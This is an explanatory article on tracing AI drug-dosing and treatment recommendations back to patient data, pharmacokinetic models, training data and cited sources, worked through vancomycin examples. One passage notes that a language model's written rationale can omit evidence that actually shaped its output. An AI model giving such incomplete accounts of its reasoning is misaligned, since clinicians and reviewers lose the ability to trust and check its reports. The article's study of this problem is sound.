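# Tracing the data behind AI drug-dosing and treatment recommendations, and why clinicians need to see it

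## What a dosing recommendation rests on and what it means to trace it

Clinicians now take a good deal of advice about drugs and doses from decision support tools, which are software that gives patient-specific suggestions about diagnosis or treatment. A suggestion may come from a fixed rule, an equation, a statistical model or a language model of the kind that runs a chatbot. Each of these depends on sources such as entries in the patient's record, measurements from earlier patients, drug labels, guidelines and research papers. Traceability means that a user can follow a recommendation back to the particular data, documents and steps that produced it. Database researchers were already giving parts of this idea exact definitions in 2001, before the current wave of AI.

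In an invented but ordinary case, a 78-year-old woman weighing 60 kg has a bloodstream infection with a resistant staphylococcus. Her kidneys filter poorly, so creatinine, a waste product, has built up in her blood to 1.6 mg/dL. The tool's output is one line: vancomycin 750 mg by intravenous infusion, once every 24 hours. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that leaves the body mostly through the kidneys. Too little fails to clear the infection, and too much can injure her kidneys further.

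For that one line to be right, all of the following has to hold:

- The creatinine value is hers and it is recent. Her kidney function is also fairly steady, since creatinine lags behind a sudden change.
- The weight is a real measurement in kilograms, and not a guess that someone typed in at admission.
- The formula that turns creatinine, age, weight and sex into an estimate of kidney function works for her. In a frail patient with little muscle, creatinine runs low and the kidneys look better than they are.
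- The relation between kidney function and the speed at which the body removes vancomycin, which researchers measured in other people, holds for her too.
- The dose aims at the amount of drug exposure that current guidance recommends for this infection.
- She needs vancomycin at all.

None of this is visible in "750 mg every 24 hours". If the patient's weight is wrong, the system will recommend a different dose that looks just as reasonable.

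### Four kinds of tool

The simplest tools apply rules or look things up. Someone has turned the drug label or a hospital protocol into a table that gives a dose for each band of kidney function, and the software finds the row. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, point out that such systems are inherently auditable, because anyone can inspect the rules and reconstruct the path from input to recommendation. But their recommendations are coarse, because everyone in a band gets the same dose.

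Some software calculates the dose using a population pharmacokinetic model, a set of equations fitted to data from a group of patients that predicts a drug's concentration in the body over time. The software enters the patient's age, weight and creatinine into the equations, adjusts the prediction once the laboratory has measured the drug in the patient's blood, and searches for a dose that reaches the target.

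A third approach is to train a model on the records of thousands of past admissions. The learning algorithm finds patterns linking patients' condition and treatment to what happened next. No person writes the resulting rule, and it may not match anything in a textbook.

Other systems use a language model to answer from documents. The clinician types a question, the software fetches passages that look relevant, and the model writes an answer with citations. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, and the US platform OpenEvidence is the best-known example. Some products mix the types. Wolters Kluwer's assistant, UpToDate Expert AI, now answers dosing questions with a language model that draws on the publisher's drug reference, Lexidrug, according to the company's *AI-powered drug dosing requires trust, integration, and innovation* (2026).

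Clinicians took up this last type quickly. In October 2026, the medical journal JAMA published the first large study of how clinicians use OpenEvidence, by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million questions over that period. The average active user went from asking 18 questions a month to nearly 40.

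Of physicians' questions, 33.1% concerned treatment and management, 14.1% drug information and only 13.9% diagnosis, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an Austrian summary of the study. Clinicians also often asked about specialties other than their own. These questions made up 88% of the total in emergency medicine and 35% in the specialty with the lowest share. A consultation helps most when the subject is unfamiliar, but, as Nonalgorithmic notes, that is also when the clinician is least able to recognise a wrong answer.

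Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the data cover use but not whether the answers were right. A survey from outside the company also found widespread adoption, though at a lower level. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of responding physicians had at least one AI application in their practice (the survey's headline figure of 81% also counts those who were only aware of one). Summaries of research and standards of care were the most common use, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024.

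Vendors have published figures on the accuracy of each other's products. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports research by Doximity, a clinical AI company, in which its own dose-checking tool did better than general-purpose models. That may well be true, but Doximity has a financial interest in the result because it sells the tool.

### Traceability and the terms people confuse with it

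"Transparent", "explainable" and "traceable" mean different things when applied to a particular dose recommendation, though writers on clinical AI often use them interchangeably.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. For the creatinine value, it might show that a nurse drew the sample at 06:10, the laboratory measured 141 micromoles per litre, and an interface converted that to 1.6 mg/dL and filed it in the patient's record at 07:02. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, has a formal model for provenance called PROV. *PRISMA* (Neves, Correa and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for managing pharmaceutical information, describes PROV's three building blocks as entities (the result), activities (the measurement, the conversion) and agents (the laboratory). Provenance can be complete even if it is stored in a table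 that nobody at the bedside ever sees, whereas traceability requires that somebody can follow it.

An explanation is an account of why a system gave an output, and it may or may not include sources. For example, "The dose is low because kidney function is poor" is a decent explanation that doesn't include its sources.

Transparency about the product concerns the tool as a whole. Alu and Oluwadare, drawing on earlier work, include in it the documentation of datasets and algorithms and openness about what a system can and cannot do. A pharmacist might learn from the documentation that the developer fitted the model mainly to people under 65, which matters when the patient is 78. But the documentation is the same for every patient, so it will not show which creatinine value the tool used to calculate her dose this morning.

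An audit log is a record of system events (data read, answers produced, buttons pressed), each with a time and a user's identity, which an organisation keeps for later review. Alu and Oluwadare propose a system with both a log and source links. In their diagram, the answer and its references go to the clinician, while a separate background module writes every step to secure storage. Their paper describes a design with no prototype, but the separation is useful because the links help a clinician decide whether to give the drug, while the log helps a reviewer find out, perhaps months later, why someone gave it.

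### Where a value came from, and what justifies it

"Where does this dose come from?" is more than one question, and database theory helps separate them. *Why and Where* (Buneman and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two senses of provenance for the result of a database query. Where-provenance is the location in the source data that supplied a value. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether the result appeared.

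*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference with a small travel database. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists the tours they sell. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that sells a boat tour, and one row of the answer is HarborCruz, 831-3000. The where-provenance of the phone number is the phone cell in HarborCruz's row of the agency table. The why-provenance of the answer row is HarborCruz's entry in the agency table together with the entry for its boat tour to Monterey. The tour entry is included because HarborCruz would not be in the answer without it, even though nothing from that entry appears there.

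A set of records that is enough to guarantee a result is called a witness. A second agency, BayTours, sells two boat tours, so its row has two witnesses, either of which is enough to produce it. Suppose a dosing tool warns "reduce dose, impaired kidneys" whenever any creatinine result from the past week is above a limit, and two results are. If a pharmacist finds that one of them came from a mislabelled tube and corrects it, the warning will remain because the other result is enough to trigger it. A list of witnesses would show that either result was enough, but a plain list of every record involved would not.

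Where-provenance covers only values that a query copies, which is an important limit for dosing. If the tool looked up 750 mg in a dosing table, the software can show the cell that contains it. But if a pharmacokinetic model computed 750 mg from the patient's creatinine, weight and age, no such cell exists, and only the inputs have a where-provenance. A clinician who asks to see the source of a calculated dose is therefore asking for the inputs and the calculation.

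Cheney and colleagues also describe how-provenance, which comes closer to this. It records the way in which source records combine, written as a polynomial. For one row of another query on the travel database the expression is

$$t_1^2 + t_1 \cdot t_3$$

where multiplication stands for records used together and addition for alternative routes to the same result. So there are two ways to derive the row: use record $t_1$ twice, or combine $t_1$ with $t_3$. A computed dose needs something similar, namely the equation, the values that went into it and the order of the steps. The formal theory covers database queries, though, and carrying it over to pharmacokinetic equations (let alone neural networks) is an analogy.

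Two queries that always return the same answer can have different where-provenance. In the travel example, a programmer can take the agency's name from either the agency table or the tour table, and the output is identical. A patient's weight might likewise be recorded on both the admission form and the nursing chart. On Monday both list 60 kg, so it makes no difference which one the dosing tool reads. On Thursday, after she has lost a lot of fluid, a nurse updates the chart but not the form, and a tool that reads the form will use the old weight. Showing where the tool got the weight would have revealed this problem, which testing on Monday would have missed.

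*Data Provenance*, a set of talk slides by Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), includes the line "Data provenance ≠ document provenance". In drug information, for example, a link to a long guideline identifies the document, but the clinician still has to find the sentence or table row with the number in it and check that the row is for patients with weak kidneys.

### What a recommendation can lead back to

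Tracing a recommended dose can lead to four sources. The first is the patient's own data. The second is the dosing model, meaning the equations or trained network that turned those data into a number. The third is the model's training data, meaning the patients or texts the developer used to build it. The fourth is the published evidence, meaning labels, guidelines and papers. Which of these exist depends on the tool.

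| Tool | Patient's data | Dosing model | Training data | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and label look-up | The values that select a row | None beyond the rule | None | The label or guideline behind the rule |
| Pharmacokinetic model | Age, weight, creatinine, past doses, drug levels | The equations and their parameters | The patients behind the equations | The paper describing the model; the guideline that sets the target |
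| Model trained on patient records | Whatever fields the model reads | The trained model itself | Past patients, often thousands | Often none |
| Language model answering from documents | What the clinician types or the record supplies | Usually none | The text absorbed in training | The passages the software fetched |

The table shows why clinicians are often disappointed when they ask for "the reference" behind a model's dose. If the model was trained on hospital records, there may be no paper that recommended that dose. An accurate answer would describe the past patients in those records, which is harder to fit on a screen and harder to judge than a citation.

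A language model can show plenty of references and still draw on information it cannot trace to a source. Neves and colleagues distinguish between retrieved information, which the model can cite, and what it learned in training, which it cannot. Training compresses and merges an enormous number of documents into numerical parameters, and the links to individual documents are lost. When such a model writes "750 mg every 24 hours", the dose may come from a retrieved passage, the parameters, or both, and the sentence reads the same in each case.

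### Three awkward cases

An AI tool can cite a real source and still draw the wrong dose from it. For example, it might cite a vancomycin guideline to support a dose for a patient with kidney disease when the guideline recommends that dose only for people with healthy kidneys. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found errors of roughly this type when they put medication questions to OpenEvidence. It made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart drug, one of them dangerously high, and answered a question about managing miscarriage with a summary of research that did not apply. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes the work, and *Article of Interest* (2026), from the Wisconsin librarians' group WHSLA, singles out the errors in summarising sources as something earlier research had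 largely overlooked. A handful of test questions cannot give an error rate, but *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, also lists "interpretive errors despite accurate citations" among the tool's limitations, while crediting it with avoiding fabricated citations. According to Iamedicale's *OpenEvidence* (2026), the editorial that JAMA ran beside its usage study warned that a reference guarantees neither a correct reading of the source nor its fit to the patient.

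The recommendation is traceable if the guideline did produce the dose, because the clinician can open the guideline, find the row and see that it is the wrong one. Traceability lets someone who looks discover this mistake, but it doesn't prevent it. That is a reason to be careful with the claim in Alu and Oluwadare that every assertion in their design has the support of a known source "by construction". Restricting a model to approved documents doesn't ensure that it reads them correctly, and the paper itself lists the fidelity of citations among the problems still to solve.

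Alu and Oluwadare observe that many existing systems attach evidence to an answer after the reasoning is done. If the model produced 750 mg from its parameters and the software then looked for a paper that agrees, the paper can be used to check the dose but had no part in producing it. By the definition above, that dose is checkable but not traceable. Often a clinician will not mind, since a good paper supports the dose however the software found it. It matters when the dose is wrong and someone has to work out why, because the cited paper had nothing to do with the error.

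An explanation can be faithful, meaning that it matches what the system computed, without showing where the data came from. Suppose the screen reads "dose reduced because estimated kidney function is 27 mL/min", and that this estimate did drive the calculation. If the creatinine behind the estimate was measured three weeks ago, before the patient fell ill, the explanation is still faithful because the software did use that value, but the dose is wrong. A date next to the creatinine, which is part of its where-provenance, would have exposed the error. A developer can therefore do excellent work on explanation without improving traceability. For the most ordinary dosing mistakes, such as using an old result or a wrong weight, the date and origin of the data are probably more useful than the reasoning.

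A hospital's system could store every input, retrieved document and intermediate step in a log that no clinician can open, with cryptographic protection so that nobody can alter an entry afterwards. Alu and Oluwadare would also log each update to the knowledge base, so that an auditor could see what the guidelines contained on the day of the recommendation. For an investigation after a patient has been harmed, this is about the best record possible. An analyst could also search the log for a fault that affects hundreds of doses, which no single clinician would notice.

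But the pharmacist who has to approve the infusion at eight in the morning has no access to the log. Because the definition depends on what a *user* can follow, the same stored data makes the dose traceable for the auditor but not for the pharmacist. Making the log more secure or more detailed would not help the pharmacist, but copying the time of the creatinine sample and the name of the dosing model from the log to the screen would help considerably.

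## Tracing a dose to the patient's record and a pharmacokinetic model

The screen should show the time of the creatinine sample and the name of the dosing model because an error in either can double a patient's exposure to a drug while the recommended dose still looks ordinary. The software depends on both because it uses model-informed precision dosing, which means choosing a patient's dose with a pharmacokinetic model and updating it with the patient's own measurements. InsightRX's *From Computational Models to Agentic Clinical AI* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells dosing software, dates the idea to 1969, when Lewis Sheiner published work on whether computers could tailor doses of the blood thinner warfarin to individual patients.

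### From a creatinine value to a dose

The calculation below is illustrative and uses round numbers. Take the 78-year-old woman with the bloodstream infection, but give her healthier kidneys, with a creatinine of 0.73 mg/dL in place of 1.6. The software first estimates her creatinine clearance, the volume of blood that her kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. The usual formula, Cockcroft–Gault, is

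$$\text{creatinine clearance} = \frac{(140-\text{age})\times\text{weight}}{72\times\text{creatinine}}\times 0.85$$

with age in years, weight in kilograms, creatinine in mg/dL and the factor 0.85 for women. At 60 kg she comes out at 60 mL/min, or 3.6 litres an hour.

A population model then estimates drug clearance from kidney function. If the model sets vancomycin clearance at 0.75 times creatinine clearance, her vancomycin clearance is 2.7 L/h.

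The dose is meant to produce a target exposure, which clinicians measure as AUC24, the area under the curve of drug concentration over 24 hours. *Discrepancies Between Bayesian Vancomycin Models Can Affect Clinical Decisions* (Patanwala, Spremo and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual target for vancomycin as 400 to 600 mg·h/L. Once the drug has built up to a steady level, AUC24 equals the daily dose divided by clearance. With a clearance of 2.7 L/h, she needs 500 × 2.7 = 1,350 mg a day to reach an AUC24 of 500, or 675 mg every 12 hours, which a hospital would round.

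So far the software has used her characteristics and other people's pharmacology. After a few days the laboratory measures the vancomycin in her blood, and the software revises its estimate by Bayes' rule, which combines a prior expectation with new evidence. Her clearance becomes 2.7 × e^η, where η (eta) is zero for a typical patient with her characteristics and negative for someone who clears the drug more slowly. Leven, Coste and Mané (2022), in *Free and Open-Source Posologyr Software for Bayesian Dose Individualization*, give the quantity that most of these programs minimise:

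$$O(\eta)=\sum_j\left[\log\sigma_j^2+\frac{(y_j-f_j(\eta))^2}{\sigma_j^2}\right]+\eta^{\mathsf T}\,\Omega^{-1}\,\eta$$

Here $y_j$ is a measured drug level, $f_j(\eta)$ is the level the model predicts for that moment, and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the error the model expects between them. In general, η is a list of numbers, one for each quantity that varies between patients, and $\Omega$ describes how widely patients differ. The sum grows when the predictions miss the measured levels, and the last term grows as the patient departs from the typical one. The η that minimizes the whole expression balances these two terms and is the most probable η given the model and the measurements.

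Suppose the laboratory reports 17.9 mg/L just before a dose is due. With a distribution volume of 42 litres, the first estimate predicts 13.8 mg/L. A clearance of 2.25 L/h would reproduce the measured level exactly, but it would make her a less typical patient. With a standard deviation of 0.3 for η and 2.5 mg/L for the error, the minimum is at about 2.29 L/h. The software now recommends 500 × 2.29 = 1,145 mg a day.

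In more realistic models, exposure can't be calculated with a single division, so a program has to search for that dose. Leven and colleagues' program, posologyr, simulates different doses until the squared difference between the predicted and target exposure is as small as possible. It can also use the whole range of plausible η values to find the dose at which a chosen proportion of the simulated profiles, such as half, reach the target. Changing that proportion changes the dose.

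The inputs to the objective are also nearly everything a trace has to contain. The patient's data include the characteristics, dosing history, and drug levels with their sampling times, which *Application of Pharmacometrics in Pharmacotherapy* lists as inputs for a vancomycin tool built on the same equation. The population model provides the typical clearance, $\Omega$ and $\sigma$. Anyone who has all of these can rerun the calculation and get the same dose. This is why InsightRX argues that a language model should pass dosing questions to a pharmacokinetic engine instead of generating the dose itself. The company sells such an engine, but its argument is sound with regard to traceability, because a user can follow the inputs and equations behind the engine's dose.

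### A stale creatinine

Suppose the creatinine of 0.73 came from a blood test three weeks ago, before she fell ill, and her kidneys have since lost half their function. Her true vancomycin clearance is now 1.35 L/h, so the 1,350 mg a day that the software recommended gives her an exposure of 1,350 ÷ 1.35 = 1,000 mg·h/L. That is far above the limit of 600, but the screen still shows a predicted exposure of 500.

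Here too, the collection date would reveal the error, because most pharmacists who saw "collected 21 days ago" would order a new test.

Even a recent creatinine result can be misleading. When kidneys fail suddenly, creatinine rises 48 to 72 hours after the injury, according to *Nephrocast-V*, which describes a neural network for predicting vancomycin levels. *Association of piperacillin and vancomycin exposure on acute kidney injury* notes that filtration can fall by as much as 50%, the same drop as in this example, before creatinine changes detectably. A sample from this morning could therefore lead to the same overdose. To catch that, the clinician needs some sign of the patient's current condition, such as urine output, and the last few creatinine values in order, since a small rise over two days means more than any single result.

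A drug level would eventually expose the problem, but by then she would have had three doses. Just before the fourth, 36 hours into treatment, the laboratory would measure about 23 mg/L where the model predicted 12. Her η is also about −0.7, more than two standard deviations from typical. InsightRX's *Go beyond a simple dosing calculator* describes tools that warn users when a model fits a patient poorly, so that they can look for errors in the data or choose another model.

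Someone may also have changed the creatinine value before it went into the equation. To allow for patients with little muscle, some hospitals round any value below 1 mg/dL up to 1. For this woman, rounding cuts the estimated creatinine clearance from 60 to 44 mL/min and the dose from 1,350 to 988 mg a day. If her clearance is really 60, the lower dose would give an exposure of 366, which is too low. In a single-centre study of older patients, *Comparing Actual and Rounded Serum Creatinine Concentration*, doses calculated from the actual value came within 30% of the reference dose 65.7% of the time, against 56.7% for the rounded value. Neither method is very good, and a clinician could reasonably prefer either for a particular patient. The screen should show both the creatinine the laboratory measured and the value the software used.

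### A mistimed blood sample

The level of 17.9 mg/L led the software to cut the dose from 1,350 to 1,145 mg. That was correct if the blood was drawn just before the next dose, when the concentration is lowest (the trough). Suppose the dose was due at 06:00 but the nurse drew the blood at 02:00, and the record shows the scheduled time. In a patient whose clearance is 2.7 L/h, the concentration four hours before the trough is 17.9 mg/L. The measurement therefore matched the first estimate, and the dose should not have changed. At 1,145 mg a day, her true exposure is 424, while the screen shows 500.

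That is still within the target, so this error is milder than the stale creatinine, but it uses up most of the safety margin at the lower end. The actual collection time and the times of the doses before and after it would reveal the error. If the record has only the scheduled collection time, the laboratory's receipt time helps, because a tube received at 02:25 cannot have been drawn at 06:00.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of blood sampling time deviations on vancomycin therapeutic drug monitoring*, examined 160 inpatients at a Chinese hospital and found that staff had drawn 86% of the samples early, most often by three to four hours. The early levels exceeded the trough that a dosing platform predicted for each patient by a median of 10.8% for samples up to an hour early, 25.9% at two to four hours and 35.4% beyond four. In 40 of 137 cases, reading the early level as a trough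 led to the wrong conclusion about whether the patient was within the target range.

Those figures depend on the platform, Pharmado, whose full parameters are not public, and Guo and colleagues caution that it is not a gold standard. The direction of the error is certain, because concentrations fall between doses. An early sample is still a valid measurement if the software has the right time for it, and Guo and colleagues point out that recording the actual times and letting a Bayesian program account for them works better than any fixed rule about how early is too early.

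Whether the record has the correct times depends on the hospital's routine. *Experience of Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring in Two Multidisciplinary Hospitals in Latvia* found correct times for both dose and sample in 18.95% of cases at a hospital without a monitoring protocol and in 97.22% at a hospital with one. Small inaccuracies matter too, at least for some drugs. *Evaluation of the Robustness of Therapeutic Drug Monitoring Coupled with Bayesian Forecasting* found that, in simulations with the chemotherapy drug busulfan, a 30-minute uncertainty in the recorded times widened the spread of errors in estimated exposure from 30% to 49% when the software had only one sample.

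Old drug levels raise a similar problem, because a program may fit every level since admission, including some from before the patient's kidney function changed. *Optimizing Predictive Performance of Bayesian Forecasting for Vancomycin Concentration* found that, in intensive care patients, the standard method's median error ranged from −3.4% to −11.5%, depending on whether it used one day of past data or up to seven. If the display lists each level with its date, instead of just "based on 4 levels", the pharmacist can spot an outdated level and drop it.

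### The population model is a source too

In practice, the 0.75 in the calculation comes from a group of patients whom somebody else treated, and there are many such groups to choose from. A Japanese guideline, *Clinical Practice Guidelines for Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Vancomycin*, counts about 90 population models for vancomycin published over two decades.

Four published equations show how much the choice can matter:

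- Purwonugroho, Chulavatnatol and colleagues (2012), in *Population Pharmacokinetics of Vancomycin in Thai Patients*, fitted theirs to 212 adults and found that clearance in L/h was 0.044 times creatinine clearance in mL/min, which is close to the ratio of 0.75 above.
- *Predicted Vancomycin Dosage Requirement in Patients With Hematological Malignancies* uses a ratio of 1.08 from patients with blood cancers.
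- *Population Pharmacokinetic Modeling and Dose Optimization of Vancomycin in Chinese Patients* fitted a curve that levels off at high kidney function, using 209 patients, 39% of them in intensive care.
- *Machine learning and population pharmacokinetics* drew on 4,006 patients with sepsis and added a score for other illnesses.

Putting a creatinine clearance of 60 mL/min into each equation, with a target exposure of 500, gives these starting doses:

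| Patients behind the model | Vancomycin clearance (L/h) | Daily dose (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| Thai adults | 2.64 | 1,320 |
| Blood cancers | 3.89 | 1,944 |
| Chinese inpatients | 1.89 | 944 |
| Sepsis (illness score of 5.62) | 1.86 | 930 |

The highest dose is about twice the lowest. If a patient cleared the drug as the Chinese equation predicts but got the dose from the blood-cancer equation, the exposure would be 1,029, slightly worse than with the three-week-old creatinine. This would happen even though every value from the patient's record was correct and up to date.

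Part of the disagreement comes from real biological differences between patients. Many studies report that patients with very low white cell counts, which are common in blood cancer, clear vancomycin about 30% faster than other patients. The equation that gives the highest dose may well be right for the patients it describes, but it becomes a problem when the software applies it to others.

Models can give different results for the same patients. Patanwala and colleagues ran three well-known models, named Goti, Colin and Thomson after their first authors, on 466 vancomycin levels from 188 intensive care patients in Sydney. The mean exposures were 469, 562 and 517 mg·h/L, respectively. All three models put the patient in the same category (below, within or above the target) for only 48% of the levels. For 113 levels, or 24%, the Goti model put the patient within the target and the Colin model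 put the same patient above it, so the dose would stay the same under the first model and be reduced under the second. The estimates differed even though they already included a measured level. The study had no independent measure of true exposure, so it cannot show which model was right. Patanwala and colleagues advise running a second model when using a single level, which takes little time because the patient's data are already in the program.

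Different programs running the same model nearly always agree. When Leven and colleagues tested their program against NONMEM, the long-established software, on 140,000 simulated patients, the results differed by more than about 10% in only 0.58% of cases. The name of the model on a printout is therefore much more informative than the name of the software.

Wansing, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards precision dosing of vancomycin*, tested 21 models on patients in Hamburg who had received stem cell transplants from donors. Before any drug level was available, the models' median prediction errors ranged from −199.6% to 93.3%. The lowest value possible with the study's formula is −200%, which means predicting no drug at all, so the worst result looks more like an equation used far outside its range than an ordinary clinical disagreement. With two earlier levels, the range narrowed to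 between −50.6% and 19.1%. Measurements from the patient correct much of a poor model's error, but not all of it, and they can't inform the first dose.

The model with the best overall performance, by Okada and colleagues, was the only one built on data from transplant patients like those in the test. Its median error was −4% before any drug level was measured, but its developers had excluded people with acute kidney injury. If a transplant patient's kidneys start to fail, the model that was best for her may no longer apply within days, and only someone who knows about the exclusion would think to question it.

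Software can choose the pharmacokinetic model automatically. In *Development and Evaluation of a Vancomycin Pharmacokinetic Model Selection Algorithm*, Hughes, Faldasz and colleagues (2026) used records from 384,876 patients to compare 10 models across 129 groups defined by age, sex, body mass index and creatinine. Seven of the models were each the best for at least one group. All four authors work for InsightRX, whose product would use the algorithm, but the dataset is impressively large and the finding fits the independent studies. Automatic selection makes it more important to display the model's name, because a mistyped height can change a patient's body mass index, which can move her into another group and change the equation used to calculate her dose.

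A clinician who sees the model's name needs to know the ages, sizes and range of kidney function of the patients whose data were used to build it, whether any were on dialysis, and how ill they were. *Impact of Sampling Strategy and Population Model on Bayesian Estimates* (Ekkelboom, Hobart and colleagues, 2025) notes that validation studies under-represent people with a body mass index of 40 or more. It also helps to know which formula the developers used for kidney function, because a ratio fitted to Cockcroft–Gault values gives the wrong dose with another formula's output. The number of blood samples per patient matters too, and most patients in the data used to build the Goti model gave only one.

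The best way to find out whether a model suits a hospital's patients is to test it on them. *Predictive performance of an antibiotic precision dosing software program* (Williams, Cotta and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for five antibiotics in Australian intensive care. Before any drug level was available, about one in three predictions would have led to an unnecessary dose change. Predictions for vancomycin were better, with 71% leading to the same action as the measured exposure, although only 25 patients received the drug. A pharmacist who knew these figures would trust the program's first vancomycin dose somewhat more than its first meropenem dose.

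### Recording the link

A screen can show a collection time or a model's name only if some system has stored it and linked it to the dose. PROV, the web consortium's standard, describes such links with entities, activities and agents. Health records have their own version. HL7, the organisation behind the FHIR standard for exchanging health data, defines a record type called Provenance and maps its fields to PROV. For the creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL in the opening example, one such record could look like this:

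| PROV concept | FHIR field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Entity (the result) | target | Creatinine 1.6 mg/dL in the patient's record, version 1 |
| Activity | activity | Conversion from micromoles per litre, then filing |
| Time of the activity | occurred | 07:02 |
| Agent | agent: who | The laboratory interface |
| Agent | agent: onBehalfOf | The hospital laboratory |
| Entity (the source) | entity | Laboratory result, 141 micromoles per litre |

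The time in this Provenance record is 07:02, when the interface filed the result. The nurse drew the blood at 06:10, and that time is stored in the laboratory result itself. The difference is trivial here, but suppose another hospital sends a creatinine result that is three weeks old, and the interface files it this morning. The Provenance record will correctly show today's date, but a dosing tool that displays that date next to the creatinine would make an old value look recent, which is worse than showing no date.

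This record also does not extend to the dose. HL7 explains that Provenance covers the creation or updating of a record, while a separate type, AuditEvent, covers its use. A hospital could keep excellent Provenance for every laboratory result and still have no record connecting the creatinine to the vancomycin order. The dosing tool has to write a second record, with the recommended dose as the target and the creatinine, the weight, the drug levels and the population model as its source entities. A user can then trace the dose back to the creatinine and to the laboratory's original measurement.

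A later correction can make this link misleading. If the laboratory finds that it mixed up two tubes and replaces the 1.6 with 0.9, a link to "the creatinine result" will now lead to 0.9, a value the tool never used, and the dose will look like a miscalculation. The link should therefore point to a particular version of the result. In the fourth release of FHIR, HL7 requires the reference to include the version wherever versions must be told apart, but does not require every system to keep versions. A buyer of dosing software should ask whether versions are kept, because nobody can add missing ones later.

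### Removing sources to see which ones count

A complete set of such records lists everything the tool read, but it lists the patient's sex and the CT scan alike, without showing which of them the recommendation depended on. The formula of a pharmacokinetic equation shows this dependence, but for a trained model somebody has to test it.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of this kind on a system called Decision2Care. The system works through an emergency case by answering closed questions, such as whether to order a particular test or which diagnosis on a list is correct. A model assigns each option a probability without writing any text, and fixed rules act on the probabilities. A full work-up took a median of 2.2 seconds, compared with more than 90 seconds for agents built on language models, so it is quick to repeat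 with something missing.

The system diagnosed 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital from their records, covering 12 diseases, and was right in 86.5% on average. It then diagnosed each case again from the patient's final chart with one source removed. Among the 303 patients with a CT report, removing it lowered accuracy by 24.4 percentage points. Removing ultrasound reports lowered accuracy by 16.4 points in the 146 patients who had one. Removing lipase and amylase, two enzymes that leak from an inflamed pancreas, lowered it by 9.9 points across 152 patients, but by 54.1 points among the 37 who had pancreatitis. Removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by 1.3 points or less.

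Bao and colleagues repeated the exercise for treatment, asking again whether each drug or procedure was indicated while withholding one kind of information. Without the results for electrolytes, kidney function and glucose, the probability of ordering electrolyte replacement fell by 0.33 on average, and that of glucose control by 0.23. But 264 of the 285 average changes they report were within 0.05 of zero. For comparison, asking the same question twice with nothing removed changed the probability by 0.012 on average.

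A list of inputs would have included both the vital signs and the CT report for nearly every patient, without showing which the output depended on. A written rationale might not have helped either because, according to the paper, a language model's explanation can leave out evidence that affected its output. The removal test measures this dependence directly. It is related to feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output, but is less fine-grained.

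The test was most useful for examining individual mistakes. In four admissions the system was confident but wrong, and each time its confidence had jumped after it read a single imaging report. Without that report, it reached the right diagnosis in three of the four. In the fourth, the ultrasound report described findings compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, and the system coded that, though the recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis. A clinician who knew that the diagnosis depended on one report would know to reread that report.

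A small effect is harder to interpret, because when two sources contain the same information, removing only one changes nothing, as with the two sources for the kidney warning. The vital signs may have mattered in cases where the history already described a fever, even if removing them had little effect. Removing sources in pairs would help to settle this but would require many more runs.

A drug order can also depend on a value that is incorrect. Decision2Care checks its drug orders against kidney function using the first creatinine measurement. Removing that measurement would show how much an order depends on it, but not whether a later result had made it out of date, so the clinician still needs to see its date.

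The study tested which treatments the system chose, not how much of each drug it recommended, but a pharmacokinetic tool could run the same test on a dose instantly. In the vancomycin example, removing the one measured level raises the dose from 1,145 back to 1,350 mg a day. A pharmacist who saw both numbers would know that the entire 15% reduction depended on one blood sample, and would have good reason to find out when the nurse drew it.

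## Tracing a recommendation to the patients and texts a model learned from

Software can check how much a vancomycin dose depends on one blood level by recalculating the dose without it. Checking how much a recommendation depends on one past patient a model learned from is much harder, because the developer would have to retrain the model without that patient. A trained model contains no record of which patients led to which output.

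A model starts with arbitrary parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The learning algorithm runs a batch of past records through the model, compares the predictions with what happened to those patients, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Each parameter's final value is therefore its starting value plus small shifts from nearly all the records, and each shift depended on the ones before it. In database terms, almost every training record belongs to the why-provenance (the records that account for a result) of every output, so listing those records wouldn't help a pharmacist. A hospital that buys the model usually receives the parameters but not the records.

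### Substitutes for the missing link

A developer can at least describe the patients in the training data, as is done for a pharmacokinetic model, and say which hospitals and years the records came from. This takes little effort, and it is probably the substitute clinicians would find most useful, because it shows whether the data included anyone like the patient they are treating.

Software can also retrieve similar patients. It represents each patient as a list of numbers, measures the distance between the new patient's list and every other patient's, and shows the nearest few dozen with their treatments and outcomes. In a 2011 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland described doing something similar by hand. A 13-year-old girl with lupus had complications that seemed to put her at risk of a blood clot, and they found no good evidence on whether to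 give her a blood thinner. They searched the records of 98 children with lupus previously seen at their hospital, found that clots had been more common in those with her complications, and started the drug within a day.

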